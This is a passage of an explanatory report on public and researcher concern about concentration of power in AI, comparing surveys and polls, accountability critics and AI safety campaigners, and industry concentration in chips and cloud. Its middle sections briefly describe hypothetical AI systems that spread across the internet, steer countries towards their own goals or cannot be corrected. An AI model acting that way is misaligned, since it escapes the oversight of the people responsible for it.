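The evidence on researchers is better, because a team at University College London asked a large number of them an open question. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the replies of 4,260 of them, about 4 per cent of those invited. With such a low response rate, people with strong views could be substantially overrepresented. Of those who replied, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter of those who named a country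 worked in the United States.

Concentration of power came thirteenth, with 3.9 per cent, when 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

The exact rank of concentration of power means little, because the four categories just above it each had 4.0 per cent of the answers and a handful of different answers could have moved it up to ninth. No category had much more than a tenth of the answers.

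The way the team divided the answers matters more. Three of the categories cover complaints about who controls AI and for whose benefit:

| Category | Share of answers | An answer the team gives as an example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 3.9% | AI centralises power in a few companies because it depends on their computing, data and software |
| Profit-driven | 3.2% | People who care only about money and power own and govern AI |
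| Tech companies | 2.1% | The strongest teams work for large firms whose interests differ from everyone else's |

All three example answers would easily fit the definition of concentration of power that opens the first section. If no answer was counted in more than one of these categories, together they would total 9.2 per cent, enough for third place. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who complains about technology companies may well mention profit too.

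Other worries can also be combined. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use all describe people using AI badly, and nearly 25 per cent of answers touched on at least one of them. A broad category for power would therefore move up the list but still rank well below a broad category for bad use.

The same problem affects the paper's best-known result. O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only about 3 per cent of researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. But they count worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4.0 per cent, and some of the researchers who gave that answer may have been thinking of the same kind of catastrophe.

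A majority of the researchers surveyed agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, yet few chose concentrated power as their greatest worry. These answers are consistent, because someone can dislike the industry's influence over research and still worry more about faked videos. The statement also covered only research priorities, which are one part of the question of who controls AI.

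The answers date from 2024, before the disputes over Claude and the campaigns of 2026. Researchers may rank the problem higher now.

### What the public worries about

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that studies and teaches reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States about 16 possible concerns. Participants saw one concern at a time, in random order, and rated it from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*). About half of them also read a longer description with examples, which made no clear difference to their ratings.

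Concentration of power ranked fifth, with an average above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The study defined it as the risk that a few individuals, companies or governments could gain disproportionate control over society by monopolising advanced AI. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, AI used for authoritarian control, and job loss.

Concentration of power ranked fifth of 16 concerns. Many neighbouring items in the middle of the list are hard to separate statistically, so the gap between fifth and, say, eighth place may be due to who happened to take part. The gap between concentration of power and the top three is more reliable.

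Splitting the subject into separate items has a different effect here than in the researchers' survey. Participants could give every item the maximum score, so worrying about authoritarian control didn't limit how much concern they could express about concentrated power, but one item could still rank above the other. The study described authoritarian control as "regimes or powerful entities" using AI for surveillance and to suppress freedom, which is one of the main things people fear from concentrated power. Concentrated power can be placed in the top three if authoritarian control counts as part of it, but not if the term refers to monopolies in particular.

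Two other related items ranked lower. Handing more and more control to AI systems came seventh, and inequality caused by AI came eleventh. People may find it easier to worry about government surveillance than about a company owning too much computing power.

Concern about inequality was somewhat weaker among conservatives (a correlation of −0.22), but concern about concentration of power had no comparable link with political views. This fits the politically mixed support for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. A campaign seeking support from both conservatives and progressives would probably do better to focus on concentration of power than on inequality, even when criticizing the same companies.

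Travis M. also reports that people who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48 between items. Part of any rating therefore reflects general unease about AI. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and three-quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. Concentration of power might have ranked lower if the list had included data centres and children's access to inappropriate content, both of which became prominent political issues soon after the survey.

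In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, the British public's top three negative effects of AI were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers the same list and found the same top three. They also asked the researchers a question from a 2023 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The British public cared more than the researchers did about AI systems explaining their decisions. This concern is close to the AI Now Institute's complaint that people can't contest what a system decides about them, but the result doesn't show how much Britons mind who owns the system.

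### Why far more people agree than put it first

The most quoted American figure comes from a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 adults. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71 per cent thought large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, while 2 per cent thought they had too little. Sixty-eight per cent supported using existing antitrust laws against them.

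The Little Tech Association paid for the poll. Its roughly 200 members are technology companies, including Yelp and the email provider Proton, and they have an obvious interest in checks on larger rivals. But the sponsorship is unlikely to explain the main result, because a survey with no such sponsor found almost the same figure. Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (2021) reports that 68 per cent said in April 2021 that these companies had too much power and influence in the economy.

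The similarity makes it hard to present the 71 per cent as a reaction to AI. Most of this worry evidently existed before the current AI boom, and the newer question was about technology companies in general. The two polls used different wording, though, so the comparison could hide a small rise or fall. In the July poll, 72 per cent of people had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those described a good experience. People who like the product can still distrust the companies, as the AI Now Institute would expect.

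Other polls are more specific about AI but make agreement easier. VPA (2023), a policy programme at Vanderbilt University, found that three in four Americans thought big technology companies "should be prevented from controlling all aspects of AI", but probably few people would want one group of companies to control all aspects of anything.

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters using pairs of opposing statements. This format is usually better than asking about a single statement, because people who tend to agree with whatever they hear have to choose, but it helps only if both statements are attractive. In the pair about power, one statement favoured preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, while the other called concentration natural and opposed punishing size through antitrust or "forced sharing". Respondents chose the first by 69%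 to 16%.

In the institute's poll, people who dislike antitrust because it might slow medical research had no statement to choose that gave that reason. A 2023 poll reported by The Hill included a better case for the other side. Sixty per cent of likely voters said that Big Tech companies had too much power in the market, while 30 per cent preferred a statement describing them as the best of American innovation and capitalism. That lead was 30 points, compared with 53 in the institute's poll. The polls also differed in date and subject, so wording probably explains only some of the difference.

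The Future of Life Institute asked about other principles in the same way, which allows a rough comparison:

| What the preferred statement called for | Chose it | Chose its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | 77% | 11% |
| Protecting relationships and children | 73% | 15% |
| Making AI companies responsible for harm | 72% | 15% |
| Preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits | 69% | 16% |

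Even in a poll by an organisation that campaigns against AI monopolies, the one about monopolies had the least support of the four statements. The margin of error was 4.7 points, so the bottom three are practically tied, and voters could choose all four statements without ranking them.

Some poll statements combine several worries, so it is impossible to tell which one respondents share. In June 2026 Working Families Power, a progressive organising group, polled 2,511 working-class voters. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports that 73 per cent agreed that AI should benefit workers, and not only enrich billionaires while other people fear for their jobs. In a separate question, the same share were concerned about job losses. Agreement with the first statement could come entirely from people who are worried about their jobs and have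 no strong feelings about billionaires.

Sponsors on the other side can also choose their questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports in *New National Poll Voters Oppose Proposed Antitrust Regulations for Technology Companies* (2022) that 54 per cent of voters wanted regulators to prioritize lower prices for consumers, while 16 per cent chose keeping businesses from getting too big. Both this result and the Little Tech Association's can be accurate, because many people think the companies are too powerful but care more about lower prices.

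Sponsors also tend to find that voters care about the sponsors' own issues. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, in which protecting copyright was one of the most bipartisan issues in the country.

Worries about AI other than concentrated power also draw high agreement. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI could destroy humanity one day. Campaigners who fear monopolies and campaigners who fear extinction can each cite the agreement of roughly two-thirds of the country, but neither figure shows which concern people rank higher.

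### How much it matters to voters

The newest large poll doesn't list corporate power among its main choices. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans what the government should prioritise on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many to protect workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way.

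The answer on human control is hard to interpret here, because a model is under human control whether it obeys one chief executive or an elected government. Some people who chose it may have been thinking of rogue machines, as a truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* apparently was. Others may have wanted a say for people like themselves.

When pollsters compare worries about technology companies, the companies' power tends to rank below more immediate concerns. In Axios' *Battleground voters wary of Big Tech power* (2021), 57 per cent of voters in closely contested districts and states agreed that the large companies were monopolies with too much power, but they worried much more about privacy, data security and whether the companies paid enough tax. Boudreau (2026), in *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground*, found a similar pattern for Navigator Research, which tests political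 messages. Voters saw technology executives as corrupt elites who buy influence in Washington, but the messages that concerned them most were about harm to children and products that cost people money.

Power can still matter to voters despite these results. A voter who objects to high electricity bills or an unsafe chatbot may agree that the company gets away with this because it is too powerful. But the bill or the chatbot bothers the voter first, and a campaign has to explain the connection to power.

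People who distrust technology companies don't necessarily want to give the government more authority. In the July 2026 poll for the Little Tech Association, fewer than one in five people trusted Big Tech to manage the development of AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included Congress and small businesses. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of registered voters wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51 per cent who said this of the federal government. Some of the 54 per cent may have meant that companies should answer for their products.

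AI as a whole also ranks low among political issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat. Voters from both parties agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But AI came last among 13 issues that the 1,502 registered voters were asked about. A worry that ranks fifth among concerns about AI can therefore still have little effect on how people vote.

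Money in elections may be an exception. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports on an October poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About 85 per cent were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterm elections, compared with roughly 72 per cent for spending by AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political groups backed by AI companies.

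In this poll, voters at least compared the AI industry with another powerful interest, and they judged the AI industry more harshly. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, helped produce the poll, and what people tell pollsters about donations poorly predicts how they vote. Still, the poll suggests that worry about concentrated power is stronger when a question describes a specific way a company uses its power.

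## How does this concern differ from opposing AI or fearing loss of control of it?

People who say they worry about AI could be objecting to the technology itself, to particular uses of it, to its pace, or to who controls it. Only the last is about concentration of power, but campaigners and their critics often treat all four as one objection. *Anti-AI Explained* (Rumage, 2025) groups screenwriters, opponents of autonomous weapons and people who expect AI to kill everyone into one "anti-AI movement", but notes that someone can dislike how companies train AI without opposing the technology.

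### A test for telling the objections apart

One way to separate the objections is to ask whether each would remain if the public owned the same system, if anyone could download and run it, or if developers built it more slowly.

If public ownership or open access would satisfy someone who objects to an AI system, they object mainly to who controls it. If slower development would satisfy them, they object to the pace. If none of these changes would, they object to the technology itself or to a particular use of it. Asking whether a ban on that use would be enough distinguishes these two objections.

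The table gives the likely answers of four objectors, judging by what each has said or demanded.

| | If publicly owned | If open to all | If built more slowly | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An illustrator | Remains | Remains, perhaps grows | Remains | A use: copying her work without consent |
| The screenwriters' union | Remains | Remains | Eases a little | Control of AI at work |
| PauseAI | Remains | Grows | Mostly goes, if safety research catches up | Pace |
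| AI Now Institute | Partly remains | Partly remains | Mostly remains | Control by unaccountable institutions |

A publicly owned image generator could imitate an illustrator's style just as well as a private one, and a free one would let more people do it. Many artists have asked for consent and payment. Rumage describes Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture so that a person still sees a cow in a field but an AI model processes it as a leather handbag. Its makers at the University of Chicago want to make unauthorised copying expensive enough that companies license images instead, a goal that assumes image generators will continue to exist. An illustrator who would still object after a company had paid her, because the generator takes her commissions, objects to using AI for illustration at all.

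The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Its contract stops studios from using generative AI to replace writers. Writers may use it if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. So the guild accepted the technology and its private ownership, but wanted a say over when studios use it. A publicly owned model wouldn't give writers that say, because a studio could replace them with a public model too.

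PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt work on the largest models until meaningful safety rules exist. It wouldn't be reassured if a government laboratory built the same models, and free copies of a dangerous model would presumably alarm it more. But its founder, Joep Meindertsma, told Rumage that even if people learned how to control such systems, they would still have to decide who controls them. Otherwise, he said, "some AI company CEO will end up controlling our world". PauseAI therefore objects mainly to the pace of development, partly because it worries about who would hold power. Another group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. None of the three changes would satisfy Stop AI, so it objects to the technology itself, or at least to AGI.

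The AI Now Institute is the hardest case. Public ownership alone would probably not satisfy it. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) are suspicious of "public-interest AI", a phrase they say companies use to attract taxpayers' money, and some of their worst examples involve public bodies, such as immigration agencies. Open access wouldn't be enough either, since new developers would still depend on the cloud companies' computers. The institute does object to who controls AI, but it judges control by whether the people affected can contest a decision, and a ministry can deny them that as easily as a company can.

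Changing who owns AI would not be enough to satisfy any of the four. This is slightly surprising, since campaigners often talk as if the problem is that the wrong people own it.

The test is limited because many people hold several objections at once, and it only shows which one would remain after a given change. Some critics would also reject the question. Brennan and colleagues think the pursuit of ever larger models was a choice that suited companies with the most data and computing power. If they are right, a public body might never have built "the same system".

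### Liking the products and rejecting the path

Two statements by the AI Now Institute seem to conflict. The institute wants people to judge OpenAI's power rather than ChatGPT's usefulness, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day could agree. But Brennan and colleagues, writing for the institute, also say that nobody can fight "tech oligarchy" without rejecting the industry's current path of large-scale AI. The daily user may find this harder to accept, because ChatGPT came from that path.

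A person can mostly reconcile using ChatGPT with rejecting the path AI development is taking. Rejecting that path means opposing ever larger models, the data centres they need and the public subsidies that help pay for them. It doesn't mean thinking every product is useless, just as a driver can like her car and still vote against a new motorway. But her car will run without the motorway, whereas later versions of ChatGPT may well need the new data centres. So the user has to accept that she might lose something she likes, or hope that smaller models will meet her needs.

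Brennan and colleagues are interested in smaller models but have doubts about them. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which they say matched leading American models with far fewer resources. But Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google have also released small models, without giving up large ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected cheaper AI to increase demand, which would benefit Microsoft because it rents out computing power. Small models would therefore weaken these companies only if they replaced the large ones. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so it's unclear how good small models would be if nobody built large ones.

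The wording of *Artificial Power* adds to the confusion. One heading reads that it is time to build, "just not AI", and the next that another AI is possible. But Brennan and colleagues also describe a future they would welcome, in which AI protects employees from health and safety risks. The slogan is more opposed to AI than the rest of the text, and the institute does not reject AI altogether.

### The case for refusing AI

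Some people do refuse AI. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) uses the four headings in its title to classify efforts to defy the claim that AI is inevitable, so refusal is one option alongside taking over the technology for better purposes.

Many people who refuse to use AI products object to how companies made them. Developers trained image and text generators on artists' and writers' work without asking. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed says that the workers who label training data earn very little and often have to look at disturbing material. A person who thinks this is wrong can decline to benefit from it, as some people won't buy clothes from a sweatshop, however good the clothes are.

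Refusers can also argue that using AI makes it harder for others to refuse. Each office that adopts it brings the supplier money, and staff who don't use it start to look slow. After a few years the office may have lost the skills it would need to work without AI. Brennan and colleagues similarly complain that employers press software engineers to produce more code with Microsoft's Copilot at the expense of the engineers' own skills. On this argument, people who wait for proof of serious harm before refusing may no longer be able to refuse.

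Others ask who needs the technology. Futurism describes StopGenAI, a group that teaches the public how to avoid generative AI and raises money for people it has made poor. Crawley, one of the group's activists, says technology billionaires want AGI so that they can stop paying people to think. She also says humanity can already provide for everyone alive, which would mean that AI mainly solves a problem for employers.

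Another reason is that some decisions should stay with people even if a machine would make them accurately. The sociologist Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she started from the debate about whether algorithms distribute things fairly, and came to think it overlooks that a fair automated decision can still take away people's ability to determine their own lives.

These reasons are serious, and none of them depends on AI being useless. Refusing "AI altogether" is hard to do literally, however. The linguist Emily Bender argues that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Few people who refuse AI would object to a spam filter, and most seem to mean generative AI. *Power and politics of Artificial Intelligence* also rejects the idea that AI is a single unstoppable machine, but it calls for people to rethink the technology's role democratically.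 Rejecting that idea can therefore support either refusing AI or reclaiming it.

The main weakness of personal refusal is that it does little about systems that employers and governments use on people. Collective refusal can do more. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits protests by Google's staff with the company's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. Refusal is also much harder for some people than for others. A blind person who relies on AI to describe pictures would lose that help, so refusal is easier to defend as a personal rule than as a demand on everyone.

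### When the argument needs AI to work

Fear of losing control of AI differs from the AI Now Institute's concern mainly in how well it assumes AI will work. Most arguments for catastrophic risk assume that it will work extremely well, but the institute's argument holds even if it doesn't work well. Meindertsma imagines a system that could spread itself across the internet, steer countries towards its own goals and invent new weapons. A chatbot that can't reliably fill in a form won't do any of that, but a government office could still use it to reject benefit claims, and its mistakes would make matters worse for the claimants.

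If all progress in AI stopped tomorrow but existing systems stayed in use, PauseAI would have most of what it wants. The AI Now Institute would still have almost as much to do as before, because the same companies would own the data centres and the same employers would monitor their staff.

If a company built a system far more capable than any human, and the system faithfully obeyed the chief executive, nobody would have lost control of it in the sense safety campaigners mean. Yet power would be about as concentrated as it could be. So some arguments about concentrated power do depend on very capable AI, including the argument that a small group could use it to stage a coup.

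These assumptions affect how urgent each problem looks. People who fear loss of control want to act before anyone builds a system that people can't correct. They think a law that arrives a year late might be worthless, so it makes sense for them to accept expensive precautions on uncertain evidence. Corporate power builds up more gradually, through contracts, data centres and lost skills, so a late law still helps somebody, though less than an early one would. The contrast isn't absolute, since Brennan and colleagues warn that public spending on AI infrastructure could tie the public to the large companies for years.

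The remedies differ too. Breaking up a large developer would not make its models any more controllable, and might add another competitor to the race. Letting only one closely supervised laboratory build advanced AI might reduce the risk of losing control, but it would give that laboratory the kind of power that accountability groups oppose. Other measures would serve both purposes. For example, a safety campaigner could support the institute's call to end self-assessment by companies without changing her views.

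The split partly reflects how people define "AI safety". A simple definition counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include research on wrongful benefit refusals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition is appealing but fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organisations talk.

People can act on an argument that holds whether or not AI works without first deciding how well AI will work. But such an argument offers little guidance on how priorities should change if AI works very well. For example, a union would probably want a different plan if AI could do most of its members' jobs than if AI only helped managers monitor them.

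Brennan and colleagues also argue that AGI isn't close, citing a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have improved a great deal since that survey, so it is a poor guide to what is possible now, but the institute's main argument doesn't depend on it.

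### Does talk of AGI and extinction help the companies?

The accountability groups argue that stories about AGI, whether hopeful or frightening, strengthen the companies that tell them. Brennan and colleagues say the term is vague, and note that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. They argue that a goal this vague, and always said to be close, can be used to justify almost any sacrifice. Their example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who played down the harm data centres do to the climate. He reasoned that people are bad at coordinating to stop climate change, so advanced AI is the best hope of solving it.

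They say the story also attracts investors and gives governments an excuse to do nothing, as though the race were happening on its own. It gives more authority to people who understand the technology and less to those who understand the work, such as nurses, who may know better whether a system will help their patients.

They argue that warnings of extinction have much the same effect. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which feeds the talk of a race with China. The warnings also narrow the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, leaving out what AI is for and who decides.

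*Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday, takes the criticism further back in time. In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about power. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too general. This is weak evidence for such a large claim, because journals reject papers for many reasons, and a paper about a whole community may really be too general.

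The best-known paper in the issue is by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and effective altruism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the pursuit of AGI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and accuses the movement to build AGI of centralising power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

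Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of these movements, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development shut down, helped DeepMind get started and inspired Sam Altman's interest in AGI.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, another paper in the issue, Ahmed and her co-authors examine how the AI safety community spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Metcalf estimated that effective altruist and related nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and thought this crowded out other views. The ideas also reached Europe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that a speech to the European Parliament echoed a prominent warning about extinction, and that Yoshua Bengio, who shares that concern, later chaired a working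 group on the European Union's code of practice for AI.

These critics disagree somewhat about motives. Brennan and colleagues mostly treat AGI as a sales pitch. Torres thinks that many founders believe in it, and that profit explains at most half of what their companies do. The difference matters for campaigners, because pointing out a sincere believer's financial interest is unlikely to change his mind. But a belief can help a company whether or not its founder is sincere, so criticism of the belief's effects could be right either way.

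Torres's broader claims about safety campaigners don't describe some of them well. Torres said that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI as soon as possible, once it is safe. But Stop AI wants AGI banned permanently, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which PauseAI signed, lists people who want to replace humanity among its opponents. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether a label for such a loose group of beliefs is informative.

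Safety campaigners accused of helping the industry can reply that a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. They can also point out that they are asking for something the companies don't want. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says campaigners shouldn't trust industry, and criticises people in AI safety who still regard some developers as "good guys". In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates and oppose others.

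That spending makes it hard to believe that safety campaigners are working for the industry on purpose. But it doesn't answer the point about effects, since a company can benefit from talk of its product's enormous power while fighting the rules that talk inspires. The critics' best evidence is probably the history Torres describes, in which people who took the dangers of AGI very seriously founded companies to build it.

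### How far the camps have moved

Safety campaigners now talk about power much more like their critics do. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies are the main source of harm whichever dangers a person cares about, so both camps should build coalitions against them. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that AI is becoming "an extremely centralised form of power". Waging Nonviolence urges campaigners to connect wrongful arrests and the Hollywood strikes with warnings of extinction, and compares a safety movement to the climate movement, which wants clean energy rather than no energy.

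Most of this movement has come from safety campaigners, who have taken up the argument about corporate power. *Artificial Power* still dismissed warnings of existential risk as "fearmongering" in June 2025. The joint signatures on the Pro-Human AI Declaration are the best evidence of movement on the other side, but the AI Now Institute was not on its April list of signatories.

Some people in AI safety don't want the alliance either. The writer Anton Leicht wrote in September 2025 that a mass movement would probably end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals, according to Transformer. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, feared that passionate people who poorly understood the problem would overwhelm the field, and cited data centres' water use as a subject on which the two sides disagree.

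A wider alliance is still tempting. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article from July 2026, describes the activists' cause as benefiting from a surge of anger about layoffs, data centres and chatbots. PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That policy may lead people to suspect that the worries are interchangeable and only the demand for a pause matters.

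### Ng's complaint about tested messages

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and now runs an AI education company and an investment fund, makes a similar accusation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, saying that organisations survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group in which warnings of extinction mostly failed. Warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Ng therefore expects many such messages.

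Ng takes these subjects seriously but objects to one-sided accounts of them. He finds AI-enabled warfare alarming, calls any job loss tragic, and respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them. But he also thinks that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by hiring too many people during the pandemic. He compares the result to the fear of nuclear power, which he says was encouraged by oil companies and led to millions of deaths from air pollution. Like the AI Now Institute, he suspects large AI companies of exaggerating danger for their own benefit, and he thinks their aim is to block free models that compete with theirs.

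A message that campaigners choose because it persuades people may still be true. Testing measures how an audience reacts to a message, not whether it is accurate. For example, a hospital could test two accurate leaflets about the dangers of smoking to see which one persuades more people. Polls paid for by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Little Tech Association suggest that businesses test their messages too.

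Ng still has a point about what the public can learn from such messages. If campaigners would repeat a claim whether it was strong or weak, hearing it often is no evidence that it matters. People should then go by the data on water use or layoffs rather than how often they hear about them. Ng asks whether a group's position is consistent. A group with one demand and many kinds of supporter can pass that test, since coalitions work this way, but it fails if its leaders give a reason they think is false.

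This reflects fairly well on the worry about concentrated power, because a cynical campaigner wouldn't choose that message. It is missing from Ng's list of what works, and it came narrowly last in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. A group that only wanted to turn people against AI would do better to talk about children.

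## How concentrated is the AI industry, and why?

The AI industry is most concentrated in chips, where Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power. In cloud services, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 61 per cent of revenue. There is more competition in frontier models, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led one widely used index between March 2023 and June 2026. Nobody has reliable market-share figures for models or for the applications that run on them.

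So campaigners who say that a few companies own what AI depends on have better evidence about chips and data centres than about models.

### What counts as concentrated?

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, their Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of their squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, so a merger between large firms raises it far more than one between small firms.

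Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. The imaginary merger exceeds both thresholds, though the firms could still try to persuade a court that it was harmless.

A high concentration index doesn't prove that a firm can raise its prices or treat customers badly. *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market may be concentrated because an efficient firm has won customers from worse ones. Shapiro's other warning, which matters a good deal for cloud services, is that a broad or national figure may not match any market in which customers choose a supplier.

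### Chips

Nvidia has more than half the market for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, must therefore be above 2,500 (50 squared) for this market. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Nvidia chips also provide most of the world's AI computing power.

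A company's exact share of the AI chip market depends on whether one counts GPU sales or all AI computing power, because only the second includes TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google has mostly used TPUs in its own data centres, but it now also sells them to other data-centre operators, so it is becoming a more direct competitor to GPU makers.

Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, for Nvidia and for most of its rivals. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival, took half of Nvidia's business, manufacturing would be as concentrated as before, because TSMC makes AMD's chips too.

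Nvidia's customers find it harder to switch to another company's chips because programmers have written a great deal of AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Switching can mean rewriting and retesting that code. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that the French competition authority was worried about the industry's dependence on CUDA.

Nvidia's biggest customers have some bargaining power. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of its revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, and the richest of them, unlike start-ups, can afford to design their own chips. US officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and another line of processors, according to *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia has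 declined to comment on the investigation.

### Data centres and cloud services

Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and about a third of that went on services specific to AI. These estimates come from Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports them along with the three largest market shares, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives the smaller shares.

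| Company | Share of cloud revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2% | 4 |
| CoreWeave | 2% | 4 |
| All others | 24% | small, because many firms share it |

The squared market shares of the named firms add up to 1,342, and the remaining firms probably bring the index to between 1,350 and 1,400. That puts the world cloud market well below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The market isn't clearly becoming more concentrated either. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the top three firms had 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent the year after that. They were back at 61 per cent in 2026. Amazon lost three points in the last of those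 years, and Google gained three.

The result depends on which services and countries are counted. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) notes that the research firm Gartner, which counted a narrower set of services, put Amazon's share at about 37 per cent in 2025. That share alone would add 1,369 to the index. An inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British market, so those two companies alone put the index there at 1,800 or more.

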